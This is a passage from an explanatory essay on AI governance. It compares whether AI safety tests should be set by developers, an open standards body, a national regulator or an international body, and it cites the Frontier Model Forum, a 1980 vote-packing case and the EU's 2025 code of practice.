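| An open standards body | Organisations that can afford to send experts | Large companies outvoting or outlasting the others |
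| A national regulator | The government and the regulator's officials | Political pressure or close ties to the industry |
| An international body | The most influential member countries | Slow agreement and weak enforcement |

Developers know their models best and can change a test within days of discovering a new danger. But when they set standards by themselves, outsiders have little say. The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security reports that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. A forum like this is much better suited to sharing urgent warnings, which it could pass on to developers outside it, than to deciding who may release a model.

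An open standards body would let universities, customers and small companies take part, but openness alone does not prevent an industry from packing a vote. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring in buildings. Steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. An AI standards body could cap each industry's share of the votes and pay the expenses of members who could not otherwise attend.

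A regulator can make a standard compulsory, which solves the antitrust problem and gives evaluators the authority Karpf wants them to have. It also gives the government a say over every powerful model. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Trump administration might be tempted to use safety approval to reward loyal companies. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make this harder. A new agency that regulated only AI might also grow close to the few companies it supervised. Karpf cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's argument that the FTC could already do much more to enforce the law against AI companies.

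An international body could cover Chinese developers too and give the most exposed countries a say, as the Toda Peace Institute proposes. Its standards would still need national laws to back them, and the United States and China could each block a rule they disliked. The body would therefore help smaller countries most if the United States and China had already agreed on the basic limits.

Dividing the work would keep any one organisation from controlling the whole process. A standards body could design the tests, independent laboratories could run them, and a regulator could decide what happens to a model that fails. The European Union has tried a partial version of this. Independent experts drafted its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the European Commission enforces the law behind it. Most leading American developers signed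 the code. Meta refused, but it must still obey the law and can choose how to show that it does.
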